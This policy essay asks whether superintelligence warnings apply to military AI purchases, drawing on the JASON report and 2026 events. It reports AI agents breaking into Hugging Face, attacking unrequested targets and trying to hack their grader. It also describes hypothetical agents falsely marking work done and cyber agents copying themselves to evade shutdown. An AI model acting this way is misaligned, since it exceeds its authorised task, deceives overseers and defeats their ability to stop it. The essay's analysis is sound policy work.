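# Do Scientists' Warnings about Superintelligence Bear on Military AI Decisions Today?

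## What the scientists warn of and what militaries are fielding

Superintelligence usually means a machine that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. No laboratory has demonstrated one. Since 2014, some prominent scientists have warned that if someone builds such a machine, people may be unable to direct, correct or stop it, which is called loss of control. Over the same years, armed forces have been buying artificial intelligence (AI) for present use: guns that fire on their own at incoming missiles, software that proposes targets and, lately, the language models behind commercial chatbots. Near-term military AI means systems of this sort that are in use now or up for a decision within a few years.

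Whether the warnings bear on those purchases depends a good deal on the warning. The early ones concerned a hypothetical machine decades away. Some from 2026 concern software only a step beyond what companies already run, with predicted dates months away.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence, though definitions vary. A US order of September 2026 renamed AI as a whole "super intelligence", a usage broader than the scientists' because it covers any chatbot.

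### The warnings from 2014 to 2026

In 2014, the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking, the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, warned about machines more intelligent than people. Their article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, had appeared by 6 May, according to a University of Cambridge notice (2014). They argued that such a machine's intelligence would let it improve its own design repeatedly, an idea they traced to Irving Good in 1965. They imagined it outsmarting financial markets, manipulating leaders and developing weapons "we cannot even understand".

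The scientists committed to very little about timing. They argued that no physical law rules out superintelligent machines, and they compared the world's inaction to ignoring a message from aliens who will arrive in a few decades. That analogy should not be read as a forecast. The scientists asked for research.

The four also wrote that militaries were considering weapons that choose and eliminate their own targets. In the near term, they said, the outcome would depend on who controlled the technology, and only in the long term would it depend on "whether it can be controlled at all". The scientists themselves therefore distinguished present weapons from future superintelligence at the outset.

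Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk then signed a January 2015 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. The letter was milder than what followed. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn That AI Military Robots Could Ignite*, it urged people to avoid AI's pitfalls while exploring its use against disease and poverty.

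In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, condensed the warning into one sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it, as did the heads of several leading AI companies. Extinction is the extreme case of a global catastrophic risk, which is a risk of death or ruin on a worldwide scale (authors set the threshold in different places). The sentence didn't specify a kind of system, a mechanism or a date, so people with quite different fears could all sign it, but a procurement officer can't use it to evaluate a product.

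The Future of Life Institute released the next statement, on superintelligence, on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes it as building on the previous one. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wilczek signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

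In the accompanying press notice, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which the institute's website now dates to 2026, Hardin (2026) defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin reported that leading experts think it is less than ten years away, though surveys are needed to show how many experts agree. In the same notice, Bengio named two routes to harm: malicious use, and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals other than those its makers intended. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official of the US National Security Council, referred instead to AGI and said that nobody should release it until its developers know that it cannot escape human control.

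Hardin wrote that the 2025 signatories favour controllable tools for specific problems, and one of them, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, listed strengthening national security among the things such tools should do. A defence buyer could therefore sign the statement and still approve a narrow targeting aid without contradiction.

The warnings changed in 2026, largely because of one incident. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned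 but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, the process that the four scientists had imagined in 2014. He wrote that it was now starting to happen across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

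Amodei's botnet does not require superintelligence. He took the behaviour of existing agents and asked what the same behaviour would lead to in more skilled ones, so his warning is the easiest to compare with a product on sale today. He calls this a worry, and no one has measured the 6 to 12 months. He also has an interest in the matter, because he sells the technology he describes and wants governments to hold his competitors to the same commitments. But he has not always favoured delay. In 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world, he thought slowing down made little sense.

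Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He again rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Defence ministries give a similar reason for buying AI quickly.

Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely and won a Nobel Prize in 2024, went to the US Capitol on 16 September 2026, as Fourlis (2026) reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Senator Bernie Sanders had convened the event, and Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed the other speakers as Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. The briefing was private, so Hinton's words come from press reports. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress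 To Act* (2026), which relays an NBC report, quotes him as giving lawmakers "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to legislate. He gave a separate timeline for the arrival of superintelligence, saying that many researchers now expect it in "only a few years", where predictions had once run to 30 or 50. He again gave self-improvement as the mechanism, telling reporters that AI was already designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down.

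In November he made a more concrete prediction of a smaller disaster. The Hungarian news site 444, summarising an interview in the Guardian, reported that he expects an AI "Chernobyl" perhaps this year or next, by which he meant a worldwide blackout caused by an AI attack, or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. He thought humanity would recover and leaders would at last pay attention. He likened the summer's agent incidents to Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, although in September he had called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl". His larger fear remained, and *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) quoted him, from an interview with Channel 4 News that month, on the creation of "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

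An earlier remark by Hinton bears more directly on military buyers. He said on a podcast, quoted in Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*, that people misusing AI accounts for "most of the risks and all of the short-term risks", and he treated the danger from machines that no longer need people as separate. Taken at face value, this would put nearly every current defence purchase outside his superintelligence warning. But it fits poorly with his reading of the summer's events, since nobody had told those agents to attack Hugging Face.

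### The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons

News reports often group these warnings with an open letter against autonomous weapons, because many of the same people signed it. Russell and the computer scientist Toby Walsh announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) credits Russell with the idea. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) records that Hawking and Musk signed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed. Within a day or so, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 others among the signatories.

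An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a set description. Its definition excludes cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots make every targeting decision. The letter describes autonomous weapons as feasible "within years, not decades".

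The signatories argue that if one major power pushes ahead, others will follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons need no rare materials, so every significant military power can mass-produce them cheaply. They will then reach the black market, and after that terrorists, dictators and warlords, who will find them well suited to assassination and to killing members of a chosen ethnic group. The signatories also mention, as one of many existing arguments, that a state may go to war more readily if it risks fewer of its own soldiers.

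In the 2015 letter's arms-race argument, the quadcopter does what its owner wants, and the harm comes from how many owners there are and who they turn out to be. A government could accept this argument without accepting Hawking's or Hinton's warnings about superintelligence, or the reverse. It is therefore a mistake to cite the letter as proof that scientists fear a superintelligent weapon, or to dismiss it on the ground that superintelligence is far away. The signatories also sought a different remedy, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", which would leave research on more capable AI untouched.

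### Three kinds of military system

Some military AI can do only one task. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since about 1980. Once a sailor sets it to automatic, it searches for incoming missiles, works out which ones threaten the ship, and fires at them. Nobody can give it a different task, and it cannot acquire one on its own. It is an autonomous weapon under the definition above, and it is older than every warning described here. Because it is defensive, the ban that the 2015 signatories wanted would not obviously cover it.

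A decision-support system gives commanders or analysts information, targets or options and leaves the decision to them. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US Department of Defense, combines satellite images, drone video and other feeds on one screen and marks objects that may be targets. An officer decides whether to strike. The well-known hazard with such software is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An officer who does this still has formal authority over the strike, but the software's suggestion in effect determines the decision.

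The newest AI systems that militaries are fielding are general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks without being built for each one. The Department of Defense offers them to its staff through a platform called GenAI.mil. According to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026), the platform had over 1.2 million users as of April 2026. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. The department later added models from xAI and OpenAI, along with its own search tool for policy documents. By February, every military service except the Coast Guard had adopted the platform.

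Much of the work is clerical. Officials describe using GenAI.mil to draft the reports that Congress requires, and Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, recalled a short-handed team telling him that the result was its best report in five years. But the uses are spreading beyond office work. Google's product on the platform can prepare risk assessments to guide operational planning. A task force has placed technical experts with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps to build agents into their daily work. Collins relates that during the conflict with Iran, the department deployed 100,000 agents, built by staff on GenAI.mil, to cover for employees who had resigned.

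Google's tool for building these agents works in unclassified environments and requires little or no programming. The agents typically do work such as listing the action items from a meeting, which is far simpler than breaking into another company's servers as a swarm. But unlike the Phalanx, GenAI.mil uses the same families of commercial models that worry Amodei and Hinton, and its agents will change as the companies replace those models.

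### Three tests for a purchase

Systems this different need separate answers, and three tests help to find them. The first is whether a system resembles the one the scientists described, both in the range of what it can do and in how well it does it. The Phalanx clearly does not. A general-purpose model comes closer, though any current model still falls short of a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

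A system's resemblance to superintelligence is not enough to settle whether a warning applies, because a far weaker system can pose the same danger. The next test is whether the mechanism behind the warning can operate in the system the buyer is considering. Recursive self-improvement cannot operate in a gun whose software changes only when an engineer changes it. But an agent does not need to be superintelligent to get around a restriction and finish its task, since the Hugging Face agents did something similar and were not superintelligent. For Maven, the answer depends on details such as whether the software can act on its own recommendations or only display them.

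The last test is whether the warning would change the decision. If a defence ministry already plans to keep a model off its weapons networks for ordinary computer security, Amodei's warning may be true of that model without changing the contract. But if the ministry had planned to let agents issue commands on those networks, a concern about future machines could change today's purchase by leading the ministry to require human approval at each step or delay buying for a year.

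## Arguments that the warnings do not apply to present military systems

In 2016 the Department of Defense asked JASON, an independent panel of scientists that advises the US government, whether recent progress in AI had brought general intelligence any closer. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2017), the panel answered that, generally speaking, it had not, and that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats "seem at best uninformed". The report remains useful because the panel gave its reasons in enough detail for readers to check which still hold.

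### Two meanings of autonomy

The JASON panel thought that the warnings from Hawking and Musk came from predictions about AGI, which would perform any intellectual task that a person can and sustain long-term goals of its own. The panel regarded AGI as a small research area with more publicity than results. The rapid progress since about 2010 had come instead from neural networks, which at the time learned one kind of task from a large set of examples.

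JASON supported this with the history of two games. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, a New York Times article predicted that a computer would beat a Go champion only when AI was starting to rival human intelligence. Google's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without any breakthrough of that kind. It combined neural networks with a very fast search through possible moves.

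The JASON panel also argued that people use the word "autonomy" for two different things. One is the freedom to set one's own goals, which people have and AGI would have. The other is the ability to respond to sensor readings according to a set of rules, possibly a complicated one, as in "automatic". Samsung's SGR-A1, a robot sentry for the Korean demilitarised zone, can demand a password and shoot a person who fails to give it. The machine is alarming, but it is autonomous only in the rule-following sense. JASON concluded that such weapons are not even a small step towards AGI, and that the department may have confused the public by calling them autonomous.

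If the warnings concern AGI, and present weapons are not a step towards it, the warnings have little bearing on those weapons. JASON accordingly told the department that AGI was "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to its mission. It recommended only a modest budget for AGI research and considered software that assists people a much better investment.

The claim about most computer scientists is poorly supported. JASON cited no poll, only a study panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no machine with lasting goals of its own and expected none in the near future. A Harvard study from the same year reached a different view, and later surveys have counted how many researchers worry. JASON also looked only at unclassified basic research, received no briefings on weapons under development, and cited Wikipedia in its footnote on the Korean sentry.

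The department can ignore JASON's advice, but a spokesperson told Motherboard for its article *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* that officials consider the group's reports when choosing research and future weapons programmes. Max Tegmark, one of the four scientists behind the 2014 warning, told the same outlet that he agreed with JASON that an existential threat was unlikely any time soon. His immediate concern was an arms race in autonomous weapons, which he wanted a treaty to prevent.

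Stuart Russell, another of the four, had briefed the JASON panel in July 2016. That November, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied to a similar argument. They wrote that the danger comes from giving an objective to an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who chose the objective, and that the machine need not spontaneously turn malevolent or conscious. Nobody can predict what such a process will do, they argued, and the results may be irreversible.

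On this account, the problem is that people give the system the wrong goal. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, illustrate this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food. They add that nearly any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running and to acquire resources, since it can't finish its task if someone switches it off.

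This reply refutes one step of JASON's argument. A machine can be dangerous without the freedom to set its own goals, so lacking that freedom doesn't make a weapon safe. But Dafoe and Russell were describing a process more intelligent than its makers, and the Korean sentry is not one. JASON's conclusion about the weapons of 2017 therefore still holds, but for a different reason than the panel gave. Those weapons were too narrow and too limited to find harmful, unforeseen ways of reaching a goal.

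### The problem JASON did find

The department's last question to JASON came from the January 2015 letter that Hawking and Musk had signed. Officials asked whether anyone could trust AI agents to perform correctly, and whether engineers could verify that they would. The panel called the methods for doing this immature. In the body of its report, it also described the problem as a potential roadblock to the military use of neural networks, especially in lethal systems.

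A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which training sets automatically from examples. Engineers can apply normal software practice to the code that runs the network, but not to these numbers, which determine how the network behaves and which no one can read as a set of instructions. If two teams train networks for the same job on different data, or even on the same data in a different order, they get different numbers, and the networks will probably disagree on rare inputs. There are too many possible inputs to test them all.

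JASON's example was a photograph of a panda, which a network identified correctly with 57.7% confidence. Researchers then calculated which tiny changes to the pixels would push the network most directly towards the answer "gibbon", and made those changes. The altered picture still looks like a panda to a person, but the network identified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The panel wrote that a company might tolerate occasional errors like this, but the Department of Defense probably could not.

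The panel recommended that requirements state acceptable error rates and that testers look for failures outside the conditions in which designers expect the system to work. It said testers should also remember that some errors are much worse than others and that nobody will foresee all the bad ones. JASON also suggested placing a neural network inside a larger system whose conventional parts supervise it, and warned that the department's purchasing process would have to allow for the periodic retraining that most AI models need.

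Motherboard did not mention any of this, but the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that studies security policy, did in its own summary that month. The federation called the difficulty of validation a major obstacle.

The reassuring part of JASON's report depends on weapons that follow rules, but the panel expected many future systems to use neural networks, which have no rule set that anyone wrote down. It also listed purpose-built, rule-based systems among the areas of AI that were not about to advance. The reassurance therefore applied better to older weapons than to the ones the department was going to buy next, which were the ones subject to the report's concern about verification.

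### Routine uses

Another argument is that much of what armed forces do with AI is routine. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) includes logistics and intelligence analysis among the uses, and armed forces also use AI to predict when parts will wear out and to train recruits. Warnings about superintelligence seem to add little to routine decisions such as when to replace a part.

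JASON's discussion of supply trucks illustrates the problems such buyers face. The panel imagined a convoy in which only the first truck has a driver and the rest follow. This would work on a highway, but a traffic light might change when half the convoy has passed, a truck might get a flat tyre, or the driver might make a mistake and have to reverse the whole line. JASON expected at least a decade of hard engineering before the military had self-driving ground vehicles, and none of that work involved machines with their own intentions.

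For a program that can only forecast demand for spare parts, I see no good reply, and the argument should simply stand.

This argument is weaker for tools that have a routine job but much wider abilities. A maintenance program from 2017 could only do maintenance. A language model used on GenAI.mil to draft a report for Congress can also write computer code, and whether it can run that code depends on its permissions. The Congressional Research Service's list also includes cyber operations and command and control, which few people would call routine.

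The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) argues that assessments should often cover the whole arrangement of people, procedures and machines, because harm depends on how people interpret an output and act on it. A wrong fuel forecast is a nuisance if a clerk checks it and more serious if a commander plans an advance around it. By this standard more systems deserve scrutiny, but the danger in the fuel example comes from ordinary error and does not involve superintelligence.

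### The distraction argument

Some critics go further and argue that the warnings do harm by diverting limited attention and money from the people whom AI is hurting now to a hypothetical catastrophe. In a defence ministry, the complaint would be that a team studying runaway machines could have been checking how often a targeting aid mistakes civilians for soldiers.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews by critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. In one of the sources, a 2023 editorial, Nature's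 editors argued that doomsday talk encourages nations to race for AI, and that the race makes a catastrophic conflict with AI-powered weapons more likely.

For each effect, the philosophers asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it detracts from efforts to address present problems. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT explained both the funding and the alarm about existential risk. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, usually by playing risks down. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of existential risk distracted politicians from present problems.

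They also rejected the assumption that attention is a fixed quantity, citing evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while existential risk was in the news. They judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported" but conceded that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may help with present harms but do little against an existential risk.

This is a fair rebuttal of the general claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, but the evidence is thin. Search trends and a handful of bills can't show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had warned of extinction. Other researchers have since run experiments to test whether the warnings distract people. One of the philosophers behind the rebuttal works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised several of the warnings, and two work at Belgium's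 Royal Military Academy.

Their examples are also civilian. Public attention can grow, but a ministry's testing budget for the year and its supply of engineers with the right security clearance mostly can't. The distraction argument is therefore more plausible inside a defence ministry than in public debate, though its strength depends on which research the ministry would fund. A study of how a superintelligence might behave would compete with the testing of current systems, but better methods for verifying neural networks would help with both problems. JASON recommended such methods while dismissing the existential threat.

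Swoboda and colleagues examined a related argument, that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as carelessness and overconfidence. Automation bias is a military example. If the argument is right, a government could address those failings rather than superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agreed that addressing them would reduce many serious risks. But they found no good defence of the further claim that extreme scenarios need little study, partly because studying them may be the way to learn which failings matter most.

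### The argument from vagueness

A planner who takes the warnings seriously still has to turn them into military requirements that testers can check, such as ranges, error rates and deadlines. The warning that AI "might escape human control" does not specify anything a tester could measure.

In July 2017, after Musk had told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation, a columnist who disclaimed any expertise in AI criticised his argument in The Cipher Brief's *Is Artificial Intelligence an Existential Threat?* The columnist called it "intentionally vague" because neither Musk nor Hawking could predict the future, and considered it an emotional argument that drew its force from the fame of the people making it. The columnist still wanted a serious debate on the risks to begin early, provided that government laboratories and the defence industry could carry on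 without interference in the meantime.

Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, made a more technical argument against the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. They pointed out that an "autonomous weapon" might be a machine that reacts to a preset signal, one that steers itself towards a target it has recognised, or one that searches an area for a given type of target. Weapons of the time compared sensor signals with a library of known signatures, mostly of large objects such as tanks and radars, and could not detect whether civilians were nearby.

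Ganascia and colleagues wanted the letter's signatories to say what criteria their quadcopter would use to pick its victims. A criterion such as "target is moving" requires no AI. Recognising a person from a sketch while that person tries to hide is far harder, and they doubted that engineers would solve such problems within the few years the letter suggested.

The scientists were not alone in being vague. CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that autonomy had no generally agreed framework and that people underestimated how unpredictable autonomous systems are.

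Vague warnings can still lead to precise questions. Prompted by a general letter about AI's pitfalls, the Department of Defense asked JASON whether engineers could verify AI agents, and JASON's answer included advice that a test team could use. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 framework divides a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, as is already common in national security. For an AI agent on a military network, the threat might be that it looks for a way around a restriction. The vulnerability would be a password it can reach, and the consequence would be whatever stops working when it uses that password. A buyer can secure the password without first resolving the debate about superintelligence.

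Planners have also begun contingency planning for AGI itself. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND gave the US Senate a list of five security problems that AGI would raise. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his example of a sudden "wonder weapon", a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate. He also asked how policymakers should respond if an AI system became independent enough to count as an actor in world affairs. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) lists loss of control among the contingencies for which the government should have plans ready.

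Officials can run an exercise on any of these scenarios, so the subject is not too vague to plan for. But the scenarios are not precise enough to serve as specifications. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon wouldn't help an officer choose between two logistics programs, and vagueness is still a good reason to keep undefined phrases about superintelligence out of contracts.

### What has changed since 2017

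JASON's briefings ended in July 2016, and the networks it described took two weeks or less to train on 8 to 16 graphics processors. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) dates the major breakthrough to 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018.

JASON's claim that AI advances one domain at a time depended on the technology of 2017. A network then usually needed a large collection of labelled examples for each task, such as photographs of animals paired with the animals' names. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, so the text supplies its own labels, and the resulting model can handle many tasks. JASON had described this training method, but as a technique for translating sentences or answering questions about them. It also cautioned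 that there was no clear line between existing abilities and general intelligence. *AI in Context*, from the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a US body that finished its work in 2021, still described AI's abilities as narrow. JASON's claim no longer holds for the models on GenAI.mil.

JASON's distinction between two meanings of autonomy now fits some systems better than others. The panel's idea of AGI combined breadth of ability with self-chosen goals. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate performance, generality and autonomy separately. The Phalanx gun has a good deal of autonomy and almost no generality, while a chatbot that only answers questions has a good deal of generality and almost no autonomy. JASON's conclusion is as sound for the Phalanx as it was in 2017.

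An AI agent fits neither of the panel's meanings. A person gives it a goal, so it isn't free in the way people are, but it works out the steps itself, so it isn't following a written set of rules either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a task from their developers and chose a route that nobody had asked for. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a brochure from a company that sells AI to the US military, promotes systems that carry out complex tasks as well as answering prompts. The brochure is evidence of what vendors are offering, but not of how well it works. The simple clerical agents on GenAI.mil may differ only slightly from ordinary programs.

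JASON's finding on verification did not depend on the small size of networks at the time. Larger models have more parameters that nobody can interpret, and an agent that takes many steps can fail in more ways than a program that labels photographs.

Some scientists inside the US defence establishment now think the older assumptions behind military planning are failing as well. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory write that the weapons programmes already planned cannot by themselves protect the country against new AI-enabled threats. They are concerned with what enemies could do with powerful AI rather than with losing control of one's own. Still, their argument makes more capable AI a reason to reconsider purchases now, whereas JASON had advised the department to treat AGI as a side interest.

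## Arguments that the dangers carry over

Four of the mechanisms behind the warnings may also apply to today's military systems. A machine may reach its goal in a way nobody wanted, behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, or act faster than people can respond. Competition may also lead its makers to skip safeguards.

### Reaching a goal in an unintended way

In a book chapter on whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke write that AI systems already reach their stated goals in unintended and sometimes hazardous ways. They think the problem is unlikely to get easier as systems become more capable.

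The Phalanx gun has little room for this failure because it can only track and fire, but target-finding software like Maven has more. If a ministry rewards a contractor for the number of targets its software finds, the engineers may tune the software until it also marks doubtful objects, and a tired officer may approve them. An agent on GenAI.mil told to clear a backlog of overdue reports could mark them all as finished without completing them.

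The most serious military case is a cyber agent, a program that plans and carries out attacks on enemy networks by itself. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that such an agent might copy itself to other computers without being told to, because the copies help it finish its mission. Switching off one computer would then leave the other copies running. By contrast, they compare a rogue drone to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition.

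None of this requires superintelligence. Dubber and Lazar knew of no fully autonomous military cyber agent in use, and they conceded that early ones might be too fragile to work well, but they regarded the remaining obstacles as engineering problems. The Hugging Face break-in a year later made their premise more plausible, although those agents were not military. The permanent loss of control that Hawking and his co-authors described, however, would require a machine that could defeat every later attempt to remove it. A cyber agent might do terrible damage to power and water supplies, but people could still remove it, even if they had to rebuild large parts of the world's telecommunications.

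### Unfamiliar conditions

Armed forces want software that can find mobile missile launchers in images. Maas and colleagues report an argument that this will remain difficult, because nobody has enough reliable pictures of such launchers to train a system on. Enemies also hide their launchers and build decoys. A program that did well on its test pictures might therefore miss a real launcher in wartime, or identify a lorry as one.

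This danger comes from too little ability, so a more capable system might be less prone to it. The Phalanx follows rules that engineers wrote rather than learning from data, but an object its designers did not foresee could still cause it to make a mistake. General-purpose models, by contrast, learn from so much text that testers can hardly tell which situations are new to them. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nobody yet has a method for verifying whether an advanced model's military decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation.

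Better AI might not make weapons predictable in battle. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, pointed out in 2020 that commanders want to predict what their own weapons will do, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon. If autonomous weapons fight each other, each side has a reason to make its weapons less predictable, and testing can't fully remove this deliberate unpredictability.

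### Speed

The Phalanx gun has an automatic mode because a sailor may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. Navies accept this partly because the gun defends one ship against objects flying towards it. The risk is greater when fast systems face each other. Suppose two rival navies send armed drones, programmed to return fire, to patrol the same strait. One drone misreads a manoeuvre as an attack and shoots, the other side's drones fire back, and the fight spreads before either commander knows how it started.

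Bogosian's *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* defends autonomous weapons, and a reader who replied to him compared the danger they pose to the flash crash of 2010. Trading programs drove the US stock market down by around 10% within minutes, and it recovered less than an hour later. The programs were far from superintelligent, but they reacted to each other quickly and in ways their owners had not expected. Unlike the fall in share prices, deaths in an exchange of fire cannot be reversed.

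Bogosian answered that a whole war could start this way only if machines also controlled the major commands, which he did not expect soon. Governments can also put machines in a defensive posture, as they already do with soldiers. This is a good answer to the idea of an accidental world war that lasts an afternoon, but it is less reassuring about a clash in the strait, which could kill people and leave two governments under pressure to retaliate.

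Decision-support systems are meant to leave time for human judgement, but if software proposes targets faster than officers can examine them, approval becomes a formality. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, write that a "human in the loop" increasingly means someone who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. Most agents on GenAI.mil can wait for a clerk to check their work, but an agent that defends a network may be of little use if it has to wait.

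### Pressure to skip safeguards

Competition affects the people who buy and build machines, so it can make any kind of system less safe. For example, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of Defense, sent commanders a memo on 9 January 2026 titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes his statement that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If Hegseth meant "alignment" in the AI researchers' sense, he was accepting, for the sake of speed, some of the risk of misalignment that Bengio warned about.

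Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the obstacles to fielding AI and said "we are blowing up these barriers". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the new approach measures success by how quickly the department adopts a technology rather than how reliably it works.

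The pressure to skip tests is clearly present, although delay can do harm in war and a speech about barriers doesn't prove that anyone has skipped a particular test. Maas and colleagues borrow the phrase "technology roulette" for a race in which states adopt unsafe technology too early because they fear falling behind. Dubber and Lazar expect the same of cyber agents, which small states might want as a cheap deterrent. The risk is lower for an old system such as the Phalanx, because the US Navy has had decades to learn its faults. Skipping a test would be far more dangerous with superintelligence, but even an ordinary targeting aid can kill the wrong people if nobody has measured its error rate.

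### Weapons treaties as practice for AGI

Aguirre gave a further reason to act on autonomous weapons now. He argued that rival governments will one day need to agree on limits for AGI, by which he meant AI with general abilities, and that they won't learn how to do so overnight. Negotiating limits on autonomous weapons would give them practice, even if no weapon ever became a step towards AGI.

He listed seven parallels between the two problems:

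- Both technologies lead naturally to a race, and the race is dangerous.
- Armed forces will inevitably take part in autonomous weapons and may take part in AGI.
- National governments will inevitably be involved in the weapons and probably in AGI.
- Secrecy is likely in both fields, and some information will be hazardous to publish.
- Both raise serious ethical questions, including who is responsible for what a machine does.
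- In both, people may be unable to predict or control the system.
- Early versions are dangerous because they work badly, and later ones because they work well.

Aguirre thought weapons would be the easiest place to begin, because most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them, and few companies had much money at stake. Civilian bodies that set rules for AI usually leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so their members get no practice with the disputes that would dominate a race for AGI. The Future of Life Institute sought to ban lethal weapons that target people, but Aguirre thought automated defences against missiles should probably remain legal.

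Aguirre's critics doubted that a treaty on military AI would be good practice for governing AGI. A company might well build the first AGI while trying to do science or sell a service, in which case a treaty about warfare would be the wrong tool. Aguirre accepted that his argument would matter less in that case, but he wanted governments to prepare for more than one possibility. The critics also worried that a badly designed treaty would use up goodwill that governments might later need for AGI.

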